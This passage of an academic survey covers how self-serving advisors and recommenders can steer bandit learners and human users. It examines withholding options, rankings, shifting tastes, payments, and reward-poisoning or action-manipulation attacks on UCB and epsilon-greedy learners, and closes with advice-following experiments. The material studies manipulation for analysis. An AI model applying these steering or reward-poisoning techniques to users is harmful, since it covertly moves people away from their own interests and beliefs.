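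Because of this wait, the number of interactions is of order 1/δ, and Yao and colleagues prove that no system can do better in general. Cutting the chance of error δ from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many interactions. A system that saw the rewards would need only about log(1/δ), so the same cut would take about one and a half times as many. In simulations with 20 arms and δ = 1%, the method took about 4,000 interactions and found the best arm in all 1,000 test problems. A standard algorithm that treated every yes or no as an independent draw stopped after about 3,200 interactions but was right only 94.7% of the time, because early answers from an inexperienced user misled it.

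*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds that the regret of a system trying to serve the user gets worse as the user learns more slowly, and grows in proportion to T if the user's learning never converges. But an advisor who only wants arm 2 pulled doesn't need to find the user's best arm, and can gain if the user never finds it either.

### An arm the advisor never offers

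The following argument is a new derivation, not a published result. It places the explorative user in the running example, where the arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5 and arm 2 is the target.

Suppose the advisor recommends arm 2 in every round. The user would reject this only if their interval for arm 1 lay entirely above their interval for arm 2. But they have never pulled arm 1, so as far as they know its mean could be zero. They therefore accept every time, and would do so even if arm 2 never gave a reward. The advisor gets arm 2 pulled in every round without saying anything about it, and the user earns 0.5 per round instead of 0.6. The guarantee that a learner earns at least as much as they would by ignoring the advisor fails here because this user can't pull arm 1 by ignoring the advisor.

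A user with some experience of arm 1 may still never reject arm 2. The interval of an arm that the user has stopped pulling never narrows, and in Yao and colleagues' formula it slowly widens, because n keeps growing while n_i stays the same. If the user's averages equal the true means, they need about 3,050 pulls of arm 1 before any amount of experience with arm 2 could lead them to reject arm 2. The advisor could then offer arm 1 3,000 times and arm 2 forever after, without the user ever rejecting it.

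Now suppose the user pulls both arms equally often. Let the intervals have radius r = √(2 log T / n) after n pulls of each arm, and let Δ be the gap between the means. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average ever strays from its mean by more than r is negligible. Arm 1's interval then begins no lower than μ_1 − 2r, and arm 2's ends no higher than μ_2 + 2r. The intervals have separated once 4r ≤ Δ, which means

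n ≥ 32 log T / Δ²

For a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, the user permanently rejects arm 2 after at most about 1,770 pulls of each arm. With the running example's gap of 0.1, the bound is about 44,200, which is only 4.4% of the rounds. If the averages are close to the true means, a quarter as many pulls are enough.

An advisor who withholds arm 1 escapes detection only if the user can't reach that arm another way, hears nothing about it from anyone else, and doesn't wonder why the advisor never mentions it. The bound for equal sampling assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, that the user sees them as they are, and that something makes the advisor offer both arms, which it has no reason of its own to do.

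### Offering everything and teaching little

An advisor doesn't always have to remove an arm altogether, which may be impractical. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, study a consumer who doesn't know their own tastes and infers them from bundles of goods that a provider selects. The consumer's enjoyment of a bundle is the sum of fixed values for the goods in it, plus noise, and they estimate these values by regression on past bundles. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if the bundles keep providing enough varied information to tell the goods' values apart. This condition fails if the provider drops a good from every bundle.

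A provider can also keep a consumer's estimates wrong while supplying every good. Suppose the consumer overrates one good by 0.2 and underrates another by 0.2. A bundle with equal amounts of both is, on average, as enjoyable as the consumer expects, so on average neither estimate changes, and the provider can keep selling the overrated good. If the bundle has slightly more of the underrated good, both estimates can even rise, because the consumer enjoys it more than expected and can't tell which good is responsible.

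These tricks require the provider to know the consumer's errors. A provider who doesn't know them can still slow learning. Della Lena and colleagues show that the most effective way is to repeat the combinations of goods that dominate the consumer's past consumption. Recommendation systems that favour popular items do something similar, whether or not anyone intends it. The consumer learns fastest when consuming one good at a time.

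A platform may gain most by hiding a competitor when the platform's own product is good. In *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2024), consumers keep one average for each brand rather than for each product. A platform sells products of varying quality under its own brand and can sometimes hide a competitor of constant quality. In an example with numbers not taken from the paper, the platform's product is worth 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.3 in the other half, the competitor's is always worth 0.7, and the platform can hide the competitor in half of the rounds.

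If the platform never hides the competitor, the consumer learns that the platform's brand averages 0.6 and buys from the competitor. If the platform hides the competitor when its own product is bad, it makes a sale in those rounds and no others. If it hides the competitor when its own product is good, it makes 75% of all sales. A consumer who buys the brand only when there is no alternative sees an average of 0.9, so they start buying it when both are visible too. Those purchases yield 0.3 and lower the average until it settles at 0.7, where the consumer is indifferent and picks the platform's brand in half of the rounds that offer a choice.

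The consumer still earns 0.7 per round, the same as without hiding. They could earn 0.8 by buying the platform's product when it is the only one visible and the competitor's otherwise, but a consumer who chooses by brand averages can't keep doing this. Jehiel and Satpathy also show that the platform can profit even more by randomising when it hides the competitor, but this leaves consumers worse off.

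### Rankings and limited attention

In the ranking model of Agarwal and colleagues, the platform lists every item, but the user chooses only among the first w, where w is the user's attention window. The platform doesn't know w.

| Item | User's value | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the platform ranks the items by the user's taste, every user picks C and the platform earns 0.2. Its best ranking is A, D, B, C.

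| Items the user looks at | Item picked | User's value | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | C | 0.9 | 0.2 |

To build this ranking, the platform sets aside any item that another item beats for both the user and the platform, as A beats D. It orders the rest by its own payoff, then inserts each item it set aside directly after one that beats it. Putting D second helps the platform because, if B were there instead, a user who looked at two items would pick B and the platform would earn 0.5 rather than 0.9.

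Agarwal and colleagues prove that this ranking is the best one for every attention window w, so the platform doesn't need to know w. Their proof also shows that a user who looks at w items can pick a given item only if there are at least w − 1 others that they like less. The platform's influence therefore shrinks as users look further down the list, and a user who reads the whole list always gets their favourite.

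The platform has to learn its own payoffs from what users pick, and it can't force them to pick a particular item. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm keeps an average payoff and a confidence interval for each item. To fill the next place on the list, it takes the item users have picked least often among those that no other item clearly beats. It then adds all the remaining items that the user likes less than that one, since the user won't pick them, and repeats the process with the items left. When the algorithm misplaces an item and a user picks it, the platform gets a new observation of an item it was unsure about, so it can make each mistake only a limited number of times.

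The platform's regret, measured against the ranking it would use if it knew its payoffs, grows like log T, even if an adversary chooses the attention windows. With n items the bound is of order

Σ_i log(nT) / (payoff of item i − 1 minus payoff of item i)

where the items are in order of payoff. Agarwal and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better in the worst case when users' tastes are fixed. If an adversary sets the payoffs instead, and the attention windows come from a known distribution, another algorithm keeps regret to order √(nT). In incentivised exploration, some arms stay out of reach because no honest-looking recommendation of them would be credible. A ranking has no such problem, since the user doesn't have to believe that the first item is any good.

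### When the order is also a message

Some users draw inferences from the order in which they see options. Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, consider a platform that sells a familiar product and a new one on which it earns more. The platform knows which product suits the consumer better and chooses which one the consumer sees first. Some consumers always buy the first product, while others may incur a search cost to look at the second.

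If consumers don't know how the platform decides the order, its preferred outcome is to always put the more profitable product first, so the order reveals nothing. If they do know, the platform can also use the order to persuade them. When consumers think the new product is moderately likely to suit them, the platform makes first place good news about a product. Consumers then stop searching sooner and are better off than under secrecy. When they think the new product is unlikely to suit them, the platform makes first place bad news. Those who see the familiar product first suspect that the new one would suit them better and look at it too. Consumers who can't search buy what they see first, so they get the wrong product more often than under secrecy.

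Requiring platforms to disclose how they rank products can therefore help or harm, depending on what consumers already believe. Boleslavsky and colleagues also find that the benefit disappears if the platform can send a separate recommendation under a public rule. The platform then persuades through the recommendation and always puts the profitable product first.

### Short menus

An algorithm that narrows many options down to a few can help a user even when its ranking differs from theirs. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver with three routes to choose from. Alone, she picks the best route 90% of the time and mistakes the second best for it the other 10%. A map service wrongly ranks the worst route above the second best and shows her only its top two, the best and the worst. She now always picks the best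 route, because the one she used to confuse it with is gone.

The general result compares two algorithms that differ only in the order of two items. Reversing the user's order for those items helps when they are the two the user values least, and hurts when one of them is the user's favourite. If only the favourite has value, the ideal algorithm ranks it first and the others in reverse order of the user's preferences.

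The preferences of Song and colleagues' algorithm differ from the user's, but it isn't designed to promote a particular option. A self-serving advisor could use the same effect by offering its target arm next to a clearly worse one, much as item D protects item A in the ranking example. Song and colleagues also show that when one algorithm serves people with different tastes, even maximising their total welfare can leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen alone.

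### Exposure that changes tastes

In all these models the user's tastes stay fixed, although the user may not know them. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) instead studies a recommender whose only goal is to change what people prefer. Type 1 users prefer arm 1, and type 2 users prefer arm 2. The recommender sees the type of each arriving user and shows them an arm. If the user likes it, the population shifts slightly towards the type that prefers that arm, and otherwise it shifts towards the other type. The recommender wants as many type 1 users as possible.

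Let b_ij be the probability that a user of type i likes arm j. Showing arm 1 to a type 1 user moves the population towards type 1 with probability b_11. Showing them arm 2 does so with probability 1 − b_12, because a bad experience with arm 2 strengthens the preference for arm 1. The recommender should therefore show arm 1 only if b_11 > 1 − b_12, and otherwise the arm this user likes less. The same reasoning applies to type 2 users. Whatever the starting point, the expected share of type 1 users approaches

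d_2 / (d_1 + d_2)

where d_1 is the chance that showing an arm to a type 1 user shifts the population towards type 2, and d_2 is the chance of the opposite shift from a type 2 user.

In one of Nadkarni and colleagues' examples, type 1 users like arm 1 with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.1, and type 2 users like either arm with probability 0.6. The recommender's best policy is to show type 1 users arm 2, which most of them dislike, and type 2 users arm 1. Then d_1 = 0.1 and d_2 = 0.6, and the share of type 1 users rises to 86%, compared with the 57% the formula gives if everyone sees the arm of their own type. In the long run, only 17% of users like what they see under the best policy, compared with 66% if everyone sees the arm of their own type. This dissatisfaction doesn't hurt the recommender in the basic model, because users can't leave.

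Opinions shift more slowly if each interaction makes them harder to change. The distance to the final share then shrinks like a power of time instead of exponentially. In the example, suppose 100 past interactions have shaped opinions at the start. After 900 more, a fifth of the distance remains if opinions harden, and less than 0.2% if they don't. A recommender that doesn't know the probabilities can learn them by Thompson sampling, with regret that grows like log T. Setting aside an initial period for experiments works less well, partly because it uses up the time when tastes are easiest to change.

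Tastes can also shift when the algorithm has no such goal. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a bandit algorithm designed for users with fixed tastes, though its recommendations gradually pull their tastes towards the recommended options. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what users like. But the more it exploits its current estimates instead of exploring, the more it can polarise users.

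### How far menus can move tastes

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a user who chooses from menus and whose tastes change with their past choices. In each round the recommender shows k of n items, and the user picks one with probability proportional to its score. The scores depend on the user's memory, which is the share of each item among their past picks. The recommender earns a different amount from each item and doesn't know how memory affects the scores.

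Even a recommender that does know can't always match the best fixed way of choosing menus. Some menus give good results only late, and only if the recommender has used them from the start. By the time it finds this out, the user's history is too long to offset. Agarwal and Brown therefore use a weaker standard, the best mix of items that the recommender could get the user to choose whatever the user's history. For suitable types of preferences, their algorithm's regret against this standard grows roughly as T^(3/4). They see the difficulty of offsetting a long history as a reason to show varied content, because a user who has gone far down a "rabbit hole" of similar content may be hard to bring back.

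Steering is much easier if the user's memory of old picks fades and liking grows with familiarity. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) shows that the recommender can then compete with nearly any mix of items, including one made up almost entirely of a single item. One method is to put the target item in every menu and fill the remaining places with the items the user knows least.

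A new calculation illustrates the effect with ten items, menus of two, and a score for each item of 0.01 plus 0.99 times its share of remembered picks. If tastes were fixed and equal, a target that appeared in every menu would get half the picks. With these changing scores, its share starts at half and climbs to about 99%, because each pick makes the next more likely while the alternatives stay unfamiliar.

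This result depends on liking growing roughly in proportion to familiarity. Agarwal and Brown show that without a pattern like this, it can be computationally infeasible even to approximate the best self-sustaining mix, and a recommender facing a user with a short memory may need an impractically long time to learn what works. Complicated tastes therefore give users some protection, although users can't choose to have it.

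### Why influence on tastes is harder to judge

Regret compares what the user earned with what another arm would have earned, so it only works if an arm's value to the user stays fixed. If an advisor misleads the user about arm 2, the arm's true mean still determines the size of the mistake, which the user could in principle recognise. But if the advisor changes how much the user enjoys arm 2, the arm no longer has a single value to use in the comparison.

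Suppose a user initially gets 0.6 from arm 1 and 0.5 from arm 2, but after long exposure to arm 2 gets 0.4 from arm 1 and 0.8 from arm 2. Each pull of arm 2 gives them 0.1 less than arm 1 by their original tastes, but 0.4 more by their new ones. They might have objected at the start and be content at the end, and the regret from pulling arm 2 would be zero if measured by their final tastes. They might even have wanted the change, as when a user of Agarwal and colleagues' fitness app comes to enjoy harder workouts.

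*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. This limits change without deciding which tastes are right, but whether a system exceeds the cap depends on the baseline. In the example from *Influencing Bandits*, the recommender raises the share of type 1 users to 86%. That is 29 percentage points more than if it had shown everyone the arm of their own type, but only 14 more than if it had picked arms at random. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the appropriate baseline varies with culture and personal development. A cap on distance also treats good and bad changes alike. The proposal is aimed mainly at changes that leave people worse off, but identifying those again requires choosing between the old tastes and the new ones.

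Another possible standard is what users want to happen to their tastes. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their original preferences from changing too much. For example, someone might turn down a video they would enjoy because they don't want to become a person who watches such videos. An advisor could respect or override that wish. This standard doesn't help with users who have never thought about how they want their tastes to change, or whose views on this have changed along with their tastes.

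It can also be hard to tell whether an advisor has changed a user's tastes. Della Lena and colleagues model a consumer whose tastes are fixed but whose estimates can shift and contradict one another in ways that look like changing preferences. A user who switches from arm 1 to arm 2 may have discovered that they always liked arm 2, come to believe something false about it, or grown to like it. Sampling both arms for long enough would correct a false belief but leave a changed taste in place. However, if exposure shapes tastes, the sampling may itself change what the user likes.

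## Payments and altered rewards

An advisor that can pay the user doesn't need private information to steer them. A user who knows the mean rewards switches to the target arm once the payment exceeds the gap in reward. Suppose the advisor in the running example earns 0.3 each time the user pulls arm 2. A payment just above 0.1 makes arm 2 worth just over 0.6 to the user, so they pull it in every round. The advisor keeps just under 0.2 per round, and the user earns slightly more than they would without the advisor.

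The advisor has to pay the user every round, because the user returns to arm 1 as soon as the payments stop. Over 1,000 rounds, the advisor pays out about 100 of the 300 it earns.

An advisor that can only pay has no reason to steer the user to an arm if the user would lose more than the advisor would gain. Its best arm is therefore the one with the highest sum μ_a + w_a, which is 0.8 for arm 2 and 0.6 for arm 1. If it earned only 0.08 from each pull of arm 2, it would lose money on every pull it paid for. An advisor that can persuade, and that sees whether arm 1 is about to give a reward, can get arm 2 pulled 80% of the time however little it earns from each pull. With a gain of 0.3 per pull, that advisor would earn 0.24 per round by persuading, which is more than it would earn by paying. Paying is better when the advisor gains more than 0.5 from each pull of arm 2.

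### Paying users to explore

Frazier and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, studied a well-meaning advisor that pays one-time users to try arms. Everyone sees all earlier results, so the advisor can't get users to explore by information alone. Each user pulls the arm with the highest expected reward plus payment. The advisor wants a high total reward, discounted over time, while spending little. In the worst case, the best policies randomise in each round between letting the user pull the arm that looks best, which is free, and paying the user to pull the arm that an optimal long-run policy would choose.

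Some users care less about money than others. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, give the example of a professional photographer, who may be much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount. They extend the randomised policies to users who differ in this way and show that knowing more about how each user values money can only improve the advisor's guarantees.

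Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, drop the prior beliefs and assume that users choose the arm with the highest average reward so far. The smallest payment that works is the gap between that average and the average of the arm the advisor wants. This gap can differ greatly from the gap in true means. If two arms have true means of 0.9 and 0.1, but their averages over the first twenty results happen to be reversed, the advisor can get the worse arm pulled without paying and would have to pay 0.8 for the better one.

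If the advisor pays users to follow the UCB algorithm, no payment exceeds the bonus that UCB adds to the recommended arm's average. Wang and Huang show that with two arms the payments total at most about 16 log T / Δ, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the true means. For means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a million rounds, this limit is about 2,200. An advisor that pays 0.1 per round to have the worse arm pulled every time spends 100,000. Paying for exploration costs less because the advisor needs less and less of it as results accumulate.

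Returning users who are learning need even less payment to explore. In *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a company wants to know which product is best on average for users with different tastes. For the first half of the rounds, it only watches as users try the products for their own benefit. In the second half, it pays for the trials it still needs. With enough users, the payments fall almost to zero. A user might refuse a bonus in the hope of getting more later, so the company announces that it will never make another offer to anyone who refuses one.

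Payments can also distort what users report, since people who receive a discount tend to rate a product more highly. In *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (2019), the advisor and later users see only the sum of the true reward and this distortion. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, report that regret and total payments can still stay of order log T when the arms don't change. Their own algorithms keep both growing more slowly than T when the arms change. A self-serving advisor might welcome the distortion, because every paid pull of arm 2 would raise that arm's ratings and reduce the payment the next user needs.

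### Paying a user whose rewards the advisor cannot see

In a principal-agent bandit game, the advisor has its own mean reward for each arm, w_a, which it also has to learn. It offers payments, then sees which arm the user pulled and its own reward, but never the user's. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives the example of a healthcare provider that pays patients to take their medicine. The provider can often see whether they take it, but not how they weigh the benefits against the side effects, which the patients may still be working out themselves.

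Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, model a user who usually pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and payment. With a small probability, which shrinks roughly like 1/√t by round t, the user pulls some other arm instead. The smallest payment that gets arm a pulled in a normal round is

π_a(t) = (the user's highest average in round t) − (the user's average for arm a)

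The advisor doesn't know the user's average reward for each arm, but it can search for the right payment by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments. Suppose the averages are 0.62 for arm 1 and 0.47 for arm 2, so a payment of 0.15 would make up the difference. The advisor offers 0.5 for arm 2, and the user accepts. The user also accepts 0.25 but refuses 0.125, so the advisor next tries the midpoint of those two offers, and continues in this way towards 0.15.

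If the user explores by chance at the first offer and pulls arm 1, the advisor wrongly concludes that 0.5 is too little. It then never offers less and ends up paying more than three times what it needs to. If the user pulls arm 2 by chance at a low offer, the advisor wrongly concludes that the offer is enough. The payment needed also changes during the search, because the user's averages change with every pull.

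Liu and Ratliff's algorithm handles these problems in phases, each longer than the last. The advisor drops arms from its list of candidates as it learns. At the start of each phase, it pays for some pulls of the dropped arms. These pulls add to its costs, but it needs them because the right payment for any arm depends on the user's highest average, which may belong to a dropped arm. If the user had pulled that arm only a few times, one lucky result could make every payment too small.

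For each arm in contention, the advisor then repeats the halving search on the order of log T times, so that the user very likely doesn't explore during at least one of the searches. The advisor can't tell which one, so it adds a safety margin to each result and tries the resulting payments from lowest to highest, moving to the next when the user refuses too often. It therefore never has to go above the payment from a search in which the user didn't explore.

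Finally, the advisor decides which arms to drop. It seeks the arm with the highest sum μ_a + w_a, but it can estimate only w_a. To compare the sums, it offers a payment on each arm equal to its own average from that arm plus a constant, with a little extra on the arm it is testing. A user who adds these payments to their own averages picks the arm with the highest sum. The advisor repeats the test and drops the arm if the user usually picks another.

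The advisor's regret is the gap between its payoff and what it would have earned if it had known the right payment in every round. With K arms, T rounds and a user who explores, regret grows like K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a user who never explores, a simpler version of the algorithm reduces this to √(KT). With two arms and a million rounds, the two figures are about 12,600 and 1,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. Regret is higher with the exploring user because the advisor needs a larger safety margin and more pulls of dropped arms. Dogan and colleagues' earlier bound grew like T^(11/12), and it applied to an easier case in which the user picks the truly best arm when not exploring. It is not known whether any algorithm can beat T^(2/3) for the exploring user, since the best known lower bound is √(KT).

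Choosing payments can be harder still when the users change over time. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) considers users of several types who arrive in an order that an adversary may choose. The advisor's regret can grow in proportion to T if it doesn't know in advance how each type behaves and can pay for only one arm at a time, but regret of order √T is possible if it does know.

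### Payments that rarely fall due

When users affect one another's rewards, an advisor can sometimes steer them with payments that shrink to almost nothing. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each user's regret grows more slowly than T. The paper uses versions of the stag hunt, a game about cooperation. In a two-player version, each hunter chooses stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 1. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1/2 whatever the other does, and one who chooses stag alone gets 0. Both choosing stag and both choosing hare are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone, so learners can settle on hare.

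To move both hunters to stag, the advisor promises each a small bonus α for choosing stag, plus 1 more if the other chooses hare. Stag is then the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Once both choose stag, the advisor owes each hunter only the bonus.

The same method works for any equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, if all players choose at once. A player loses at least α by leaving the target, so a player whose regret per round is ε can leave it in at most ε/α of the rounds. Up to constants, the advisor pays α + ε/α per round, which is lowest when α = √ε. If regret grows like √T, then ε is about 1/√T, and both the average payment and the share of rounds off target shrink like T^(−1/4). Over a million rounds that is about 3%, ignoring constants. The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough,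 because low-regret learners can stay in a worse equilibrium until the advisor has spent it.

The average payment can't shrink to zero if the target isn't an equilibrium. In the running example, arm 2 earns the user 0.1 less than arm 1 in every round. The following bound is a new derivation for an advisor without inside information. Let x be the share of rounds on arm 2, p the average payment and δ the user's regret per round. The user earns 0.6 − 0.1x + p, which must be at least 0.6 − δ, so

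p ≥ 0.1x − δ

An advisor that wants arm 2 pulled almost always must therefore pay almost 0.1 per round, however cleverly it varies the payments.

In games with several stages, the advisor may see only the moves that players actually make, so it can't reward them for what they would have done in situations that didn't arise. To persuade a hunter to choose stag without also paying hunters who already cooperate, it must attach the payment to situations that don't arise when everyone chooses stag. In one of Zhang, Farina and colleagues' games with n hunters, such situations are so rare that the payment would have to exceed n/2. So no fixed cap on payments per round works for every game. If the cap can grow like T^(1/8), steering is possible again, and the average payment shrinks like T^(−1/8).

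### Payments as a way to learn what users want

The advisor in Zhang, Farina and colleagues' work knows the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an advisor can learn those payoffs. Binary search doesn't work on every no-regret learner, because old payments can affect later choices, much as old results do for a mean-based learner. It can also fail because a learner that has so far outperformed every fixed arm can choose badly for a long time without building up regret.

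The method for a single user starts with a payment of 1 on every arm. After each round, the advisor lowers the payment on the arm the user pulled and raises the others, keeping the total fixed. Over time, the payments average out near the point where the user is indifferent between the arms. In the running example, they would average about 0.95 on arm 1 and 1.05 on arm 2, a difference equal to the 0.1 gap between the user's rewards on the two arms.

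The method works on any no-regret learner, but improving its accuracy tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. It also requires large payments while it runs. In the example, the advisor pays about 1 per round to learn that a payment of 0.1 would be enough.

Afterwards, the advisor can steer the user to whatever leaves the advisor best off after payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues allow payments that never shrink, if the advisor's gain is worth the cost. Over many rounds, the advisor's average payoff approaches the most it could have guaranteed against no-regret learners if it had known their payoffs from the start. In the running example with a gain of 0.3, this limit is 0.2 per round.

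### Changing the rewards the user sees

An advisor that can alter rewards before they reach the user can make arm 2 look best at a far lower cost. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun and colleagues (2018) study an attacker that sees each pull and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner sees it. The cost is the total size of the changes. They prove that the attacker can make UCB and epsilon-greedy learners pull a target arm in almost all of the T rounds at a cost of order log T. For epsilon-greedy, this assumes that the chance of exploring in round t is proportional to 1/t.

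The attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms until they look worse than the target arm, whose rewards it leaves unchanged. The learner then pulls the other arms less and less often, so the attacker has fewer rewards to change. An attacker that raised the target arm's rewards instead would have to do so in almost every round, because the learner would pull that arm almost every time. Paying the learner to pull the target arm is expensive for the same reason.

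The table gives new estimates for a million rounds of the running example. The user in the first row knows the means, while those in the other rows run UCB and see only the altered rewards.

| What the advisor does | Pulls of arm 1 | Advisor's total cost | User's true average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays just over 0.1 for each pull of arm 2 | None | About 100,000 | Just over 0.6, including the payment |
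| Raises arm 2's displayed mean from 0.5 to 0.7 | At most about 11,000 | About 200,000 | About 0.5 |
| Shows every success of arm 1 as a failure | At most about 440 | At most about 265 | About 0.5 |

In the last row, the user loses about 100,000 in rewards because of changes that total at most 265. Judged by the rewards they see, arm 2 is the better arm and their regret is small. A low-regret guarantee doesn't protect them because it applies only to the rewards the algorithm receives.

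An attacker that doesn't know the means can track the true averages and lower each non-target reward just enough to keep that arm's displayed average below the target's, with a margin for its own uncertainty. An attacker that knows the means can simply subtract slightly more than the gap each time the learner pulls a better arm, which works on any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T. Subtracting less than the gap fails. For example, if arm 1's displayed mean fell only from 0.6 to 0.55, the learner would still settle on arm 1.

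An attacker can mislead a good learner with little total change to its rewards, because the learner soon stops pulling arms that look bad. An epsilon-greedy user with ε fixed at 0.1 keeps pulling arm 1 in about 5% of rounds. The attacker has to change the rewards from those pulls by slightly more than 0.1 on average, or about 5,000 in total over a million rounds.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduces the total change in rewards needed to mislead a UCB learner to order √log T and shows that this is close to the minimum. The attacker makes such large changes early on that the learner almost never returns to arms other than the target. Misleading epsilon-greedy with falling exploration still takes a total change of at least order log T, because its random pulls keep bringing it back to those arms. Zuo's attack requires that rewards can take any value. In the running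 example with a million rounds, the attacker would have to lower the reward from the first pull of arm 1 to below −5, which a user who knows that rewards are 0 or 1 would notice.

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) considers an attacker that changes the user's choice instead of the reward, so the user pulls one arm and credits the result to another. This attacker can also take over UCB at logarithmic cost. The paper proposes a robust algorithm that requires the user to set, in advance, an upper limit A on the attacker's total cost. Its regret is then at most of order max(log T, A). An attacker can make this user lose an amount proportional to T only at a cost proportional to T, as is the case for a paying advisor. The guarantee fails if the attacker's cost exceeds A.

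## Experiments with human bandit players

People in bandit experiments learn from their rewards, as learning algorithms do, but a recommendation can change how much weight they give a reward. They can therefore earn less on average by listening to an advisor, unlike a Bayesian user who knows the advisor's rule. A single recommendation before the first round can influence their choices more than a hundred rounds later.

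### One recommendation before the game

In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011), 21 people chose 168 times among four decks of cards while lying in a brain scanner. Two decks were good and two were worse, with identical payoffs within each pair. Before starting, each player received a form on which an earlier player had marked one deck. Each player knew that this advisor's pay depended partly on how much the player earned. Sixteen players received good advice and five received bad advice.

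Players chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and its identical twin 21.5% of the time, and the preference lasted throughout the game. The 20-point gap probably overstates the advisor's influence, because each choice moved from the twin to the recommended deck widens the gap by two choices. If the advice only moved choices between these two decks, players would otherwise have chosen each 31.5% of the time, and the advice raised the recommended deck's share by 10 points. The experiment can't confirm this because every player in the scanner received advice.

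Players with bad advice chose the good decks less often in the first half of the game, but had nearly caught up by the second half. Only five players got bad advice, so this is weak evidence about how quickly people recover from it.

Biele, Rieskamp and Gonzalez had already run two such experiments in *Computational models for the combination of advice and individual learning* (2009). Players first followed the advice, then explored other options, and finally returned to the recommended one. Good advice affected them more than bad advice did.

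### The outcome-bonus model

The return to the recommended option is hard to explain if advice only raises a player's initial expectations, because experience should gradually correct those. Biele and colleagues propose instead that players enjoy a small extra reward each time they choose the recommended option. In this outcome-bonus model, a player keeps an estimate q_i of the value of each option i and updates it after choosing that option:

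q_i(t+1) = q_i(t) + α · [ r_i(t) + g(i) · m · β − q_i(t) ]

Here r_i(t) is the reward in round t, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one result moves the estimate. The term g(i) is 1 if the advisor recommended option i and 0 otherwise, m is the average payoff from choosing at random, and β measures how strongly the advice affects this player. The bonus m · β is the same after good and bad results, so the player counts any loss smaller than the bonus as a gain.

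The estimate for a recommended arm therefore settles around its true mean plus the bonus. In the running example, where the arms pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, any bonus above 0.1 makes arm 2 look better than arm 1. Since m is 0.55, a β of only about 0.18 is enough. More experience doesn't correct this, because every pull of arm 2 adds the bonus again.

Biele and colleagues' players don't always choose the option with the highest estimate. The probability of choosing option i is proportional to exp(τ · q_i), where a higher τ means more consistent choices. In a new calculation with τ = 10 and settled estimates, the user pulls arm 2 in 27% of rounds without advice. A bonus of 0.1 raises this to 50%, and a bonus of 0.2 to 73%. To match the larger bonus by altering arm 2's rewards, an advisor would have to add 0.2 per pull. With the outcome bonus, the advisor needs only one recommendation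 and gives up nothing.

In the main alternative, the prior model, advice only raises the starting estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty pulls of the recommended arm remove more than 99% of any initial overestimate, so this model can't produce a lasting preference between identical decks. By one standard measure of fit, the outcome-bonus model was about 40 times as likely as a model in which players ignored the advice. A version that combined the bonus with a higher starting estimate did about equally well, and letting the bonus grow after good advice and shrink after bad advice didn't clearly improve the fit. The brain scans also fit a bonus. After players followed advice, two parts of the reward system (the septal area and the left caudate) responded more strongly to gains and less negatively to losses. But players decided for themselves when to follow the advice, so something else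 about those rounds could have contributed.

The outcome bonus may be a sensible habit. Biele and colleagues simulated both models over 100 rounds with advice that was right half the time, and the outcome-bonus learner usually earned more. After good advice, it keeps choosing the good option long after the other learner's initial optimism has worn off. After bad advice, it can find a better option sooner, because the other learner first has to unlearn a very high expectation. The outcome-bonus learner did worse only when the options were hard to tell apart and the bonus was large enough to make a bad option look best. The same can happen when an advisor promotes an arm that is only slightly worse than the user's best arm.

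### False instructions

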